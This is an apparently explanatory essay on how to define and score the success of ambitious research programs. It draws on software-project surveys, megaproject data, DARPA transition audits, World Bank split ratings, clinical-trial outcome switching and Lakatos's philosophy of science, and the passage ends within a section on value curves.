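# Defining and attributing success for ambitious research programs

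## What does it mean for a research program to succeed?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Some of it is done in programs, which are organised, funded efforts by one or more bodies to reach a stated research goal. Ambitious programs aim at results that nobody yet knows how to get, and they may run for years before anyone can tell whether the approach was sound. A funder deciding whether to support such a program wants to know how likely it is to work. The program's own plan is a poor guide, because the people who wrote it believe in it. Forecasters therefore often look at how many earlier ambitious programs worked.

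A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges to be similar to a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome of interest. Suppose a foundation collects twenty past programs that each set out to solve a hard scientific problem within ten years, and judges that four of them did. The base rate is 20%. If the foundation then gives a new program of the same kind a 20% chance before considering particulars such as its staff, method or early results, that 20% is called its prior.

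Deciding which programs succeeded can take months, because the record of a real program is seldom a clear yes or no. One common problem is goal drift, a change in what a program is trying to do, whether or not the change was announced or justified. A program that drifts may miss its original goal and reach its final one. Another problem is partial delivery, where a program reaches only some of its stated goal. For example, a vaccine may protect adults when the plan was to protect infants too. Even a program that delivers in full may have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. If a rival was a month away from the same result, that difference may be close to nothing.

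A strict judge might count two successes among the foundation's twenty programs, a base rate of 10%, while a generous judge might count nine, a base rate of 45%. The two can agree on all the facts and differ only in their success rule, the rule for turning a program's record into a score.

### Three questions behind one rate

The answer to "How often do such programs succeed?" depends on what counts as success. Success could mean that someone reached the goal by a given date, that the program itself reached it, or that without the program the result would have come later, in a worse form or not at all.

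Suppose that in 2005 a foundation gives a new institute $40 million to develop, within ten years, a blood test that detects pancreatic cancer early enough for surgery. The institute tries two approaches, and both fail in clinical trials. In 2013 a company that started before the institute opened, and that used none of its findings, brings such a test into hospitals. The goal was met by 2015, but the institute neither delivered the test nor made any difference to its arrival. A forecaster who asks only whether the test existed by 2015 will record a success, while one who looks at the institute will record a failure.

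If the institute had finished a month before the company, it would have delivered the test but made almost no difference. If its own tests had failed but the company had built on its public bank of blood samples, the institute would have delivered nothing it promised, yet the company's test might not have existed without it. Impact is therefore not simply a stricter standard than delivery, and a forecaster cannot estimate it by slightly lowering the forecast for delivery.

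The success rate also depends on whether one counts goals or programs. If five programs pursue the same goal and one reaches it, the record is one success out of one by goals, but one out of five by programs. Counting by goals suits someone asking whether the world will have a working method for aligning very capable AI systems by some date, while counting by programs suits a research group weighing its own plan. A funder with money for one more program needs to know what it would add to the efforts already under way. This is the hardest of the three questions, and neither count answers it.

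Delivery is the easiest of these to check, because a third party can compare a program's results with its promises. For that reason, published success rates nearly always measure delivery, as do the data on software, construction and defense discussed below.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

A forecaster who defines success as delivery must still decide what counts as delivery. Research evaluators commonly distinguish outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are what a program produces, such as papers, prototypes and datasets. Outcomes are the ways other people use those outputs. Impact is the benefit or harm that results from that use.

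The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France shows how a project can succeed by some of these measures and fail by others. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, writing for the Cato Institute in 2017, described it as a technological success and a financial failure. The tunnel works, so the project succeeded by output. It only partly succeeded by use, because passengers find the tunnel fast and convenient but revenues came to half the forecast. Construction cost 80% more than planned, and Flyvbjerg put the total loss to the British economy at $17.8 billion. The project failed by the measure of net benefit used in a later economic evaluation he cites, which concluded that Britain would have been better off without the tunnel.

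A project can also be delivered flawlessly and still fail in use. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), the Oxford researcher Alexander Budzier describes a German supermarket company's new accounting system, which cost €500 million. The system launched on schedule and won industry awards. After fifteen months, a new chief executive shut it down and wrote off the full cost because it did not suit the way the business worked.

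Outputs are the easiest measure of a research program's success, because papers can be counted in the year they appear, whereas use may take a decade to show and benefit even longer. But almost every funded program publishes something, so a base rate that counts publications will be close to 100% and almost useless to a funder. A base rate that counts benefit would be much more informative, but it is too early to judge many recent programs, and the older ones worked under conditions that may no longer hold.

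### Software projects and the Standish definitions

Researchers who study software projects have argued for three decades about how much the choice of a definition of success matters in practice, and their data allow a fairly direct answer.

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American research firm, published the CHAOS report, a survey of software projects. It rated 16% of projects successful, meaning that they finished "on time and on budget, with all features and functions as initially specified". Another 53% were challenged, meaning that they reached operation, but late, over budget and with fewer features than specified. The remaining 31% failed, meaning that their owners cancelled them during development. Read literally, these definitions don't cover a project that ran late but stayed within budget and kept every feature. The firm later counted a project as challenged if it missed any one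 criterion. None of the definitions depends on whether anybody used the software or gained from it.

The 16% became standard evidence that software development was in trouble. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, tested it by applying Standish's definitions to their own data, which covered 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects worth hundreds of millions of euros in total. They found that the Standish figures did not reflect the reality of those cases at all.

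Eveleens and Verhoef trace the problem to Standish's definitions, which measure only how accurately someone estimated cost, time and functionality in advance, not whether the project was any good. The measure is also one-sided, because it counts overruns against a project but not underruns, however large. A team that forecasts twenty months and takes ten will pass, while a team that forecasts ten and takes eleven will fail, despite its far better forecast. Eveleens and Verhoef object that managing by this measure teaches managers to pad their estimates, which corrupts good estimating practice. They add that Standish averaged figures from organisations that estimate in different ways and with unknown biases, which makes the average meaningless.

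These objections also apply to research, but while a software manager gains by promising little, a research group competing for a large grant may gain by promising a great deal. Judging results against promises then penalizes the boldest applicants. If two groups have identical findings, the one that promised a cure fails and the one that promised a better understanding of the disease succeeds. A base rate calculated this way depends on both the results and the size of the promises, so a forecaster who applies it to a new program assumes that its promises are about as ambitious as those of the old programs.

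The Standish Group later changed its definition of success. Its *CHAOS Report 2015* applies two definitions to one database of more than 25,000 projects from fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Under the "traditional" definition, a project succeeded if it kept to its budget, took a reasonable time compared with the estimate and delivered many of the planned features. The "modern" definition keeps the time and budget requirements but replaces the features requirement with customer satisfaction, whatever the original scope. The percentages for the two definitions are as follows.

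| Year | Successful, traditional | Successful, modern | Challenged, traditional | Challenged, modern | Failed, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 39 | 29 | 39 | 49 | 22 |
| 2012 | 37 | 27 | 46 | 56 | 17 |
| 2013 | 41 | 31 | 40 | 50 | 19 |
| 2014 | 36 | 28 | 47 | 55 | 17 |
| 2015 | 36 | 29 | 45 | 52 | 19 |

The modern definition gives a success rate seven to ten points lower than the old one, even though it allows any change of scope, because many projects that met their targets for time, budget and features left the customer dissatisfied. Standish defends the switch by arguing that every project, even a very small one, has an evolving target and should not be marked down for it. This is one possible answer to whether a program should be held to its original or its revised goal.

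The older of these two definitions, as worded in 2015, requires a good number of the specified features, whereas the 1994 version required all of them. The rise in the success rate from 16% in 1994 to 36% in 2015 therefore combines any real improvement with the effect of an easier test. Standish also recorded six attributes of success separately (time, budget, features, closeness to the organisation's goal, value and satisfaction), and between 40% and 62% of projects met each one. The success rate for the same projects ranges from below 30% to above 60%, depending on the criterion.

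Research goals are often loose, so another Standish finding is relevant here. The firm rated each project's goal on a five-point scale from precise to distant. Under the modern definition, 22% of projects with precise goals succeeded, against 38% of those with vague ones, and the firm advised its clients to stop striving for clarity. Vague goals may leave teams room to find what the customer needs. It is also easier to satisfy customers who never said exactly what they wanted, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. A forecaster who scores research programs by how content their sponsors were should expect the scores to favor programs that never committed to precise goals.

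The success rate is much higher when researchers also ask about use and benefit. Varajão and Trigo, in *Assessing IT Project Success*, asked 193 IT project managers to rate the last project they had completed for an outside client from 1 (total failure) to 7 (total success). About 90% of the ratings were above the midpoint and 62% were in the top two levels, whereas Standish's 2020 report put success at 31%. Clients were still using the product in 82% of cases, which gives the managers' high ratings some outside support.

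The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to. Varajão and Trigo asked only about completed projects, which excluded the cancelled ones that make up a fifth of Standish's total. The managers also rated their own projects. Their overall ratings correlated more strongly with the project's benefits to the client (0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) than with keeping to schedule (0.54) or budget (0.36). The Standish criteria therefore seem to capture rather weakly what project managers mean by success.

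### The Oxford project database

The steepest fall in any of these rates is in Flyvbjerg's database of large projects, which range from dams and highways to IT systems and Olympic Games. His co-author, the journalist Dan Gardner, explained in a 2023 interview with Mind Tools that every big project starts with a promised cost, duration and set of benefits, such as a number of passengers. The database, which then held more than 16,000 projects, shows how many met those promises.

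In presenting their book *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% did both and also delivered the expected benefits. Fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to budget also kept to schedule, and about one in seventeen of those that did both delivered the benefits. The database behind these figures has since grown past 22,000 projects, and the results have hardly changed. Budzier, who works with the data at Oxford, gave the Project Management Institute figures of 50%, 8% and 0.5% in July 2026.

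Adding success criteria lowers the success rate by an amount that depends on how often the same projects meet all of them. In his article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg estimated that about one megaproject in ten is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its promised benefits, and concluded that roughly one in a thousand succeeds on all three. Multiplying the rates this way is correct only if the three outcomes are independent. If the same tenth of projects met all three targets, the answer would be one in ten, a hundred times higher. In Standish's data the criteria overlap almost completely, since around 38% of projects met the time, budget and features criteria together and only 40% met the hardest single criterion. The Oxford data show far less overlap between budget and schedule. Part of the difference may come from tolerance, since Standish accepts a "reasonable"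 estimated time. Building a prior for a research program by multiplying the chances of its separate milestones risks the same error.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner read their result as a failure rate, with 99.5% of big projects failing to deliver all their core promises. That is a fair claim about promises, but it goes much too far as a claim about which projects were worth doing. Budzier himself offers the Sydney Opera House as a counterexample. It went 1,400% over budget and took almost three times as long as planned. It is a disaster by the Oxford test, yet it became one of the best-known buildings in the world and helped to remake the city's reputation.

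In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) uses public data on all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016 to compare final costs and benefits with the forecasts made when the decision to build was taken. Of the schemes with cost data, 42% came in on or under budget, and the median overrun was 2.4%. Of those with benefit data, 93% had benefits at least equal to their costs. About 37% met both tests, or 55% if a 10% overrun is allowed. Chapman says that the reading is a matter of perspective. The same results can be described as 93% of schemes succeeding or as 63% failing at least one test.

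Chapman's 37% and Flyvbjerg's 0.5% differ partly because they use different tests of benefit. Chapman's main test asks whether a road was worth its cost, while the Oxford test asks whether a project delivered what its planners promised. In Chapman's data, 93% of the roads pass the main test. Only about a third pass a rough version of the stricter Oxford test, because the ratio of benefits to costs came out below the forecast in 67% of the schemes. Chapman also left out schedule, the condition that causes most of the drop at the second step of the Oxford figures. English road-building is also a favourable case, because it is a routine business with a single experienced client.

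The other side's weaknesses are at least as serious. The Oxford database is not open to outside researchers, and Chapman argues that claims are hard to regard as secure when nobody else can check the data. For transport projects, the published analyses measure benefits by comparing traffic in the first year of operation with the planners' forecast. This comparison tests the forecast but cannot show whether the benefits exceeded the costs, because a road with 80% of its expected traffic may be an excellent investment. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, had answered earlier critics by insisting on one consistent baseline for overruns and on keeping outliers in the data. That is good advice for anyone compiling a reference class, but it leaves open what a missed forecast implies about a project's worth, and Chapman has the stronger argument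 on that question.

### Technology transition in defense research

Most of these data concern projects in general, not research moonshots. The people who commissioned a motorway or an accounting system knew that such things could be built. An ambitious research program may have an impossible goal, and its sponsors may consider a well-documented dead end worth the money. Neither 0.5% nor 36% is therefore an estimate of a moonshot's chance of success, but the figures show how much the success rate for the same projects can change with the definition of success.

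A closer reference class seems to be the programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for radically new technology. DARPA has a long history and typically runs programs for three to five years. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how often DARPA's work moved from research to military users. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 but gives no success rate, because DARPA had defined and assessed this transition too inconsistently across programs for GAO to report one reliably.

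According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA listed a project on keeping barnacles and algae off ships' hulls as a transition because the work had gone on to further development. GAO's auditors classed the same project as no transition because its funding had ended. Both descriptions may be true, and the Defense Department had no standard definition to decide between them, so each agency could use its own.

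Even with an agreed definition of success, the denominator would have been a problem. GAO describes the 150 programs as "successfully completed", so a program that DARPA stopped early would not have been counted. A funder estimating the chance that a new program will succeed needs to include the programs that were stopped early, because leaving them out makes the success rate too high.

From a random sample of ten programs, GAO identified four factors behind successful transitions: military or commercial demand, a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest, cooperation with the eventual users, and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals. Ten programs are too few to support firm conclusions, but the last factor seems to conflict with Standish's finding that vague goals do better. The different definitions of success may explain this, since a device must meet a specification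 before it can be handed to the navy, and pleasing a customer may not require that.

In 2001, the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation near Washington, had already recommended a better system for recording DARPA's transitions. The Defense Department accepted GAO's three recommendations only in part and then declined to act on them. GAO closed them as not implemented after DARPA representatives confirmed in 2018 that they planned no further steps.

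Other programs in the same department report high success rates. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) reviewed 20 programs meant to move technology from the laboratory to military users. Those that kept figures reported that between 56% and 86% of their projects made the transition, with an average above 70%. It would be a mistake to apply that average to a research moonshot, because the programs reported their own rates, over differing periods, and most of them chose technologies that were already fairly mature. The department grades maturity from 1, where basic principles are just turning into applied research, to 9, where the technology works in its final form under mission conditions. Many of the programs required at least a 6 before they would take on a project.

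The programs also defined a transition differently. Nearly a quarter of the 545 transitions they reported for 2010 to 2012 went to test centres, industry or other research organisations for further development, rather than to military users. SwampWorks, a Navy program for high-risk ideas, reported a 75% transition rate, but 43 of its 56 recent transitions were of this kind. Its officials considered a project successful if it showed that a risky technology was feasible enough for someone else to develop. That standard is defensible for high-risk research, but it is far easier to meet than getting a technology used at sea.

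The Army, Navy and Air Force each run a branch of the Manufacturing Technology program, which allows a cleaner comparison. The Army reported a transition rate of 79%, the Air Force 70% to 80%, and the Navy 57%. The Navy's branch may have been less effective, but it also used a stricter definition of success. It counted a project only when a manufacturer had put the technology into practice, and only some of the projects that reach a user get that far.

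Most of the 20 programs stopped following a technology soon after they stopped funding it, so they could not say what became of it. The Navy's largest program, Future Naval Capabilities, was an exception. It had the highest transition rate, 86%. A Navy review board traced the 155 products that the program had delivered to weapons buyers between 2006 and 2011. It found that 21% had reached the fleet, 44% had failed to, and 35% were still with the buyers. Outcomes in this last group are censored, meaning they are not yet known. Leaving them out gives a deployment rate of 32%, counting them as failures gives 21%, and counting them as successes gives 56%.

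## Which goal counts when a program changes its goal?

Success rates like these compare what a program did with what it set out to do. Programs that run for years often revise their goals, and an evaluator must then choose which version to judge them by.

### How goals change

A program narrows its goal when it keeps the same aim but promises less, for instance by planning to treat fewer patients. It widens its goal when it promises more, and replaces it when it takes up a different problem. It redescribes its goal when its staff, after getting their results, present what they found as what they had been looking for. Redescription causes forecasters the most trouble, because the final report may show no trace of it. Some alignment research has already changed course, including Safeguarded AI, a program of the British funding agency ARIA.

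A single revision can mix several kinds of change. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Reference Annex* (2024), a set of worked examples from the World Bank's evaluation office, includes a project to improve public services in Nairobi. In 2017 the project's managers raised the target for people who would benefit directly from 1.5 million to 2.2 million. They also cut the target for people with better sanitation from 100,000 to 10,000, and dropped a target for waste collection because the project had switched to waste disposal. By the end, about 49,000 people had better sanitation, less than half the original target but almost five times the revised one. The project's staff attributed the cut to a new method of counting, so the project may have scaled back its sanitation goal by less than the change in targets suggests.

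Success can also lead a program to change its goal. President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the American charity now called the March of Dimes in the late 1930s, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. According to the charity's published history, its grantee Jonas Salk developed a vaccine that was tested in a field trial with 1.8 million schoolchildren in 1954 and licensed in April 1955. In July 1958 the charity's president, Basil O'Connor, announced a new mission of preventing birth defects. New polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 by 1962, according to Time.

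It makes more sense to count the charity's work as two programs than as one, and to close the record of the first when the second begins. A forecaster who scored the charity only against its final goal would leave out one of the clearest successes in medical research, and would be judging it by an aim so broad that nobody could say when it had been met. Failures should be treated the same way. If the charity had given up on polio in 1953 and turned to birth defects, the forecaster should record one failed program and one new one.

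The timing of the plan is weak evidence of why the charity changed its goal. By 1958, O'Connor had been preparing its next move for five years, so he started before Salk's field trial had shown that the vaccine worked. Someone reading his early plans might think he had lost faith in the polio work.

The same charity later changed a goal it was failing to meet. In 2003 it launched a campaign to make the public more aware of premature birth and to cut the US rate by at least 15% by 2010. The charity reported that awareness rose, but the rate of premature births also rose, and in 2008 the charity extended the campaign to 2020. An evaluator who accepted the new date would not have recorded a failure in 2010.

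### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to score every program against its original goal. A forecaster judging a new program knows only its current goal, and a base rate built on original goals estimates how often programs achieve what they promised when they were funded. Staff also can't improve their program's score by changing the goal later. But the rule needs a clear record of the original goal, which some programs lack. For example, people still dispute what Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s promised.

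The main drawback of judging a program by its original goal is that it penalizes teams for acting on what they learn. Suppose a funder pays a team to find the gene that causes a certain disease. In the second year the team discovers that hundreds of genes each contribute a little, so it instead develops a test that adds up their effects. The test works well and hospitals adopt it. Under the original goal, this team gets the same score as one that ignored the discovery and spent eight more years searching for a single gene.

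Scoring against the final goal avoids that result. People know more at the end of a program than at the start, and a sponsor who approves a revision presumably prefers the new goal. This is close to the Standish Group's argument that every project has an evolving target. But a team can then pass by lowering its goal to match whatever it has already done. The base rate also becomes the chance that a program will reach some goal that its team has not yet named. That may be useful to a funder who backs good people and expects them to adapt, but it is much less useful to one who wants the particular result described in the proposal.

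An evaluator can also score a program against both its original and revised goals. This shows whether the choice of goal changes the result, but calculating a base rate requires one score per program. The World Bank has a procedure for combining the two scores.

### How the split rating works

The World Bank lends money to governments for projects such as schools, clinics and power lines. When a project closes, Bank staff rate it and evaluators check the rating. In its manual for these evaluators, the Independent Evaluation Group (2024) calls for a split rating if the project's goals changed along the way. Evaluators score the project separately against its original and revised goals, then average the scores, weighted by the money spent under each. This is meant to hold the project to the level of results it promised "without penalizing the project for reasonable adaptations".

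The evaluator first takes the goals from the legal agreement between the Bank and the government, including any formal amendments. The closing report has its own statement of the goals, but project staff wrote it, and it is the document under review.

Next, the evaluator decides whether the change calls for a split. A split is generally needed if the project became less ambitious, even if the budget shrank in proportion. If the project became more ambitious, the evaluator normally uses the larger goal alone. The Independent Evaluation Group makes an exception for projects that met their original targets but missed the added ones, because judging these by the larger goal alone would penalize them for trying to do more. If the new goal is as demanding as the old one, the evaluator can use the new one, but the project's staff have to make the case that it is as demanding.

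Similar rules apply to changes in measurement. Replacing a weak indicator with a better one does not lead to a split. A new indicator does lead to one if it was chosen mainly because someone was already collecting the data, or if it measures what the project delivered when the old one measured effects on people.

The evaluator then rates the project on relevance (whether the goals fit the country's needs and strategy), efficacy (how far the project achieved them) and efficiency (whether the costs were reasonable). Relevance and efficiency each get one rating. Efficacy gets a separate rating for each set of goals, and each of those ratings covers the project's whole life. Results from the final year therefore count towards the original goals, even if the government and the Bank had dropped them long before.

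For each set of goals, the evaluator combines the three ratings into an outcome rating from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). Ratings of 4 or higher are in the satisfactory range. A project with "modest" efficacy, meaning it partly achieved its goals, can get at most 3.

Finally, the evaluator multiplies each outcome rating by the share of the money the Bank paid out while that set of goals was in force, adds the products, and rounds to the nearest whole number. The manual's main example is a project that aimed to improve vocational training in Rwanda and revised its goals twice.

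| | Original goals | After first revision | After second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Modest | Substantial | High |
| Outcome rating | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Money paid out | $2.9 million | $20.5 million | $5.8 million |
| Share of total | 9.9% | 70.2% | 19.9% |
| Rating × share | 0.30 | 2.81 | 0.79 |

The products add up to 3.9, which rounds to 4, or "moderately satisfactory". The project gets a 3 and fails when judged on its original goals alone. The evaluators judged the same training courses and results each time, and the three objectives (better access, better quality and a closer fit with demand) kept the same headings. The difference in efficacy therefore comes from the targets set under those headings. The second revision raised efficacy again, from substantial to high, but the outcome rating stayed at 4 because efficiency was modest.

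### Weaknesses of the split rating

The two documents work through four projects in full. The table below shows how each would fare under the three rules.

| Project | Original goals only | Final goals only | Split rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, vocational training | 3 | 4 | 3.90, rounded to 4 |
| Nepal, nutrition | 3 | 4 | 3.85, rounded to 4 |
| Kenya, Nairobi services | 3 | 5 | 4.34, rounded to 4 |
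| Liberia, health services | 3 | 6 | 5.14, rounded to 5 |

All four projects fail on their original goals but pass under both the final-goal rule and the split rating. The evaluators chose these cases to teach the method, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They do show that a split rating, which can look like a compromise, can produce the same passes and fails as the final-goal rule.

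This happens because the score weights each rating by the share of money spent under those goals. If a project spends a share *p* of its money under the original goals, with ratings *a* for the original goals and *b* for the revised ones, its score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. A score of 3.5 or more rounds to a pass. With the ratings of 3 and 4 from Rwanda and Nepal, the project passes unless it spends more than half its money before the change. A project that barely achieved its original goals might earn a 2 on them and a 6 on easier revised ones. It would still pass if it spent up to 62.5% of its money before the change.

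The World Bank's evaluators intend some of this, because they want to reward teams that notice problems early and to discourage the late "lowering of the bar" to match what a project has achieved. But an early change is weak evidence of learning. A research team that runs a decisive experiment in its first six months and then changes direction gets the same weights as a team that loses its nerve and changes direction after six months without testing anything.

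A program that changes its targets late can also score well. The Liberian health project at first aimed for clinics to review all deaths of mothers and children. In 2017 its managers reduced this target to 80%. In 2019 they cut it again, to 65% for mothers' deaths and 45% for newborns' deaths. They explained that the new figures were realistic estimates based on progress so far, so the targets moved towards what the project was already achieving. The project earned a 6 against these targets, and more than half its money was paid out while they applied. Ebola had disrupted the work badly, so the cuts may have been sensible. The 2019 cuts also didn't change the rounded score, because without them the weighted score would have been about 4.6, which still rounds to 5.

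Spending may be a poor way to weight research goals. The Independent Evaluation Group tells its reviewers not to judge the importance of a project's objectives by the money spent on each. The split rating does not quite contradict this advice, since it uses money to estimate how much of the project took place under each set of goals. That is reasonable for a loan that pays for roads or classrooms at a fairly steady pace, but research spending is often much less even. A program might spend four years and $5 million on theory, find that its original goal is out of reach, and then spend six years and $45 million building something more modest. If it rates 2 on the original goal and 5 on the revised one, weighting by money gives 4.7 and weighting by time gives 3.8. The World Bank's method gives the original goal a tenth of the weight, even though that goal may have been the whole reason for funding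 the program.

Forecasters can keep the best part of the method, judging everything a program achieved against each set of goals, without averaging the ratings. A base rate for whether programs reach the goals in their proposals should use the ratings against the original goals. Forecasters should report the ratings against the revised goals alongside these, because a program that misses its original goals but meets its revised ones may have learned something or may have given up, and the average doesn't show which happened.

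### Silent changes in clinical trials

The World Bank's procedure works because the Bank keeps dated legal records of every formal change. Most research programs don't keep such exact records. Clinical trials are an exception, because researchers have to register in advance the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year. They name one or more primary outcomes as the main test of the treatment, and usually a longer list of secondary ones. If they could choose outcomes after seeing the data, they could pick those that looked good by chance.

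In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each published paper with those in the last protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They accepted any change that the paper disclosed, because the reporting guidelines that the journals were listed as endorsing allow researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why.

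Even by this fairly generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed correcting. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, or more than five per trial. They made the required declaration for only 14% of new outcomes.

Many of the discrepancies behind the 87% figure concerned one item in a long list of secondary outcomes, so the figure doesn't show that 87% of research programs secretly change their goals. A trial's primary outcome is a closer parallel to a program's main goal, and 13 of the 67 trials (19%) either left out at least one primary outcome or reported it as a secondary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 27 studies, in which the median study found a discrepancy in primary outcomes in 31% of trials. Eight of those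 studies looked at whether the switches affected statistical significance, and the switches favored significant results in half the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received, while *The Lancet* published 80% of its letters after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all seven of theirs online.

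Some editors replied that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers reported hundreds of unplanned ones. *JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were more a matter for the people who ran it. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be poorly chosen and that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change their outcomes, but not to let them do so without telling readers.

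Undisclosed changes were common in these trials even though they had public registration, reporting guidelines and professional editors. Research programs usually have weaker safeguards. Their original proposals may be private, and the final report may be the only easily available source for their goals. A forecaster who takes each program's goal from its final report may therefore be applying the final-goal rule without knowing it, and should look for the proposal or contract before scoring any program.

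### Telling learning from rescue

Even a change that everyone knows about may be hard to interpret, because a team that revises its goal after bad results will nearly always describe the revision as a lesson learned. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) faced a similar problem with scientific theories, whose supporters can nearly always adjust them to survive contrary evidence. His solution applies to what he called research programmes, which are series of theories built around a shared core of assumptions, such as Newton's physics, rather than funded projects.

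According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a research programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new and surprising facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the theories predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia instead, and Lakatos described the Marxists' explanation as "cooked up after the event".

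In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos argued that scientists may replace any part of science as long as the replacement successfully anticipates new facts. He and Elie Zahar later relaxed the requirement that the facts be new. Under this looser rule, Einstein's theory still got credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, because he had not designed the theory to explain it.

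The same test can help judge a change of goal. The team that gave up looking for a single gene could use its new theory to predict that a score based on many genes will identify future patients at a hospital it has never studied. If the prediction comes true, the team has evidence that it learned something. But if the team announces a new goal of "mapping the complexity of the disease" that its existing data already meet, it cannot fail, and the change looks like a way to rescue the program.

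Apart from timing, this test has two limits. It helps little when a program changes its priorities instead of its theories. The March of Dimes predicted nothing about polio when it took up birth defects, but it was not rescuing a failure. A rich program may also pass too easily. Lakatos thought that a brilliant school of scholars with wealthy backers might succeed in advancing almost any far-fetched programme. One confirmed prediction from a program with a large budget is therefore weak evidence, and a forecaster should ask how many predictions the program made and how many failed.

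The most serious objection is that what looks like decline may turn out, in hindsight, to be the start of a much longer advance. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed this out. He concluded in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit. But any time limit invites the question, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

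Events later supported Feyerabend's point. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental research moved ahead. Lakatos had tried to avoid such trouble by saying that his standards were only for appraising the current state of a programme, not for advising scientists or funders what to do. Feyerabend replied that having standards which never guide a decision is hardly different from having none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes this as an open problem.

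Feyerabend's objection is strong against a funder who uses the test to decide whether to end a program now, but weaker against a forecaster scoring programs that changed their goals decades ago, because much of the evidence on those programs has come in. The forecaster still needs a time limit, and the fairest choice is to set the same one for every program in advance, such as ten years after the change. Programs that have not reached the limit then count as censored outcomes. Some errors are unavoidable, and a ten-year limit would have given the wrong answer about the IQ research, but a fixed limit prevents the forecaster from giving extra time only to favored programs.

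### Checking a change of goal

Other evidence about a change is available much sooner, including whether the program announced the change before it knew the results for the new goal. Bad results on the old goal are often an excellent reason to change course. But if a team already has good results on the new goal when it adopts it, the new goal is no longer a test. A forecaster can use contract amendments, progress reports and archived web pages to compare the date of the change with the dates of the data. If the announcement first appears in the paper or report that presents the results, it came too late to count.

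It also helps to know who approved the change. Under the World Bank's method, a revised goal counts only from the date of its formal approval, so project staff cannot backdate it. Approval by a funder who could have refused or withdrawn the money is better evidence than a research team's own decision, but it is still not very strong, because funders like to report successes too. The journal editors in the COMPare study could have insisted that researchers disclose their changes, but often did not. The reasons the funder gave at the time may be more informative than the approval itself.

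It is harder to establish whether the new goal is easier than the old one, and forecasters should not assume that it is just because it sounds less ambitious. In BetterEvaluation's *Outcome classification*, World Bank evaluators sorted the goals of 989 projects into four levels, from delivering a product to improving well-being across a country. They suspected that project teams chose modest goals to get good ratings, and 72% of ordinary investment projects did aim at the second level, which covers outcomes such as better access to services. But projects with higher-level goals did not get systematically lower ratings. This may be partly because teams chose ambitious goals where conditions were good. The study also compared different projects, not the same project before and after its goal changed.

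A more direct check is whether the program had already met, or nearly met, the new goal on the day it adopted it. If so, the new goal was easier for scoring purposes. If not, the forecaster can ask specialists who don't know how the program turned out how likely each goal was to be met, as of the time of the change. If their answers leave real doubt, a sensible default is the World Bank's practice of keeping the original goal in the score until the program shows that the new one was as hard.

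## How should partial, late and unplanned results be scored?

Even when everyone agrees on which goal counts, a program may achieve most but not all of it, reach it years late, or produce something useful that nobody planned. Scorers often want to give such a program partial credit. Whether they should, and how much, depends on how the benefit builds up as the work proceeds and on what the score is for.

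### How value rises with progress

A program's value curve relates *x*, the share of planned work done, to *v*, the share of promised benefit delivered. Both run from 0 to 1, so a program that ends with 90% of its planned work done has *x* = 0.9.

With a proportional goal, every unit of work brings the same benefit, so *v* = *x*. A charity that planned wells for 1,000 villages and dug 900 has delivered 90% of the planned benefit. With a threshold goal, *v* stays at 0 until the work is complete and then jumps to 1. For example, a telegraph cable carries no messages until it reaches the far shore. With diminishing returns, early work brings more benefit than later work, as in the simple curve *v* = 1 − (1 − *x*)². A search for asteroids that might hit the Earth is roughly like this, because the largest ones are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

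| Share of work done | Proportional | Threshold | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
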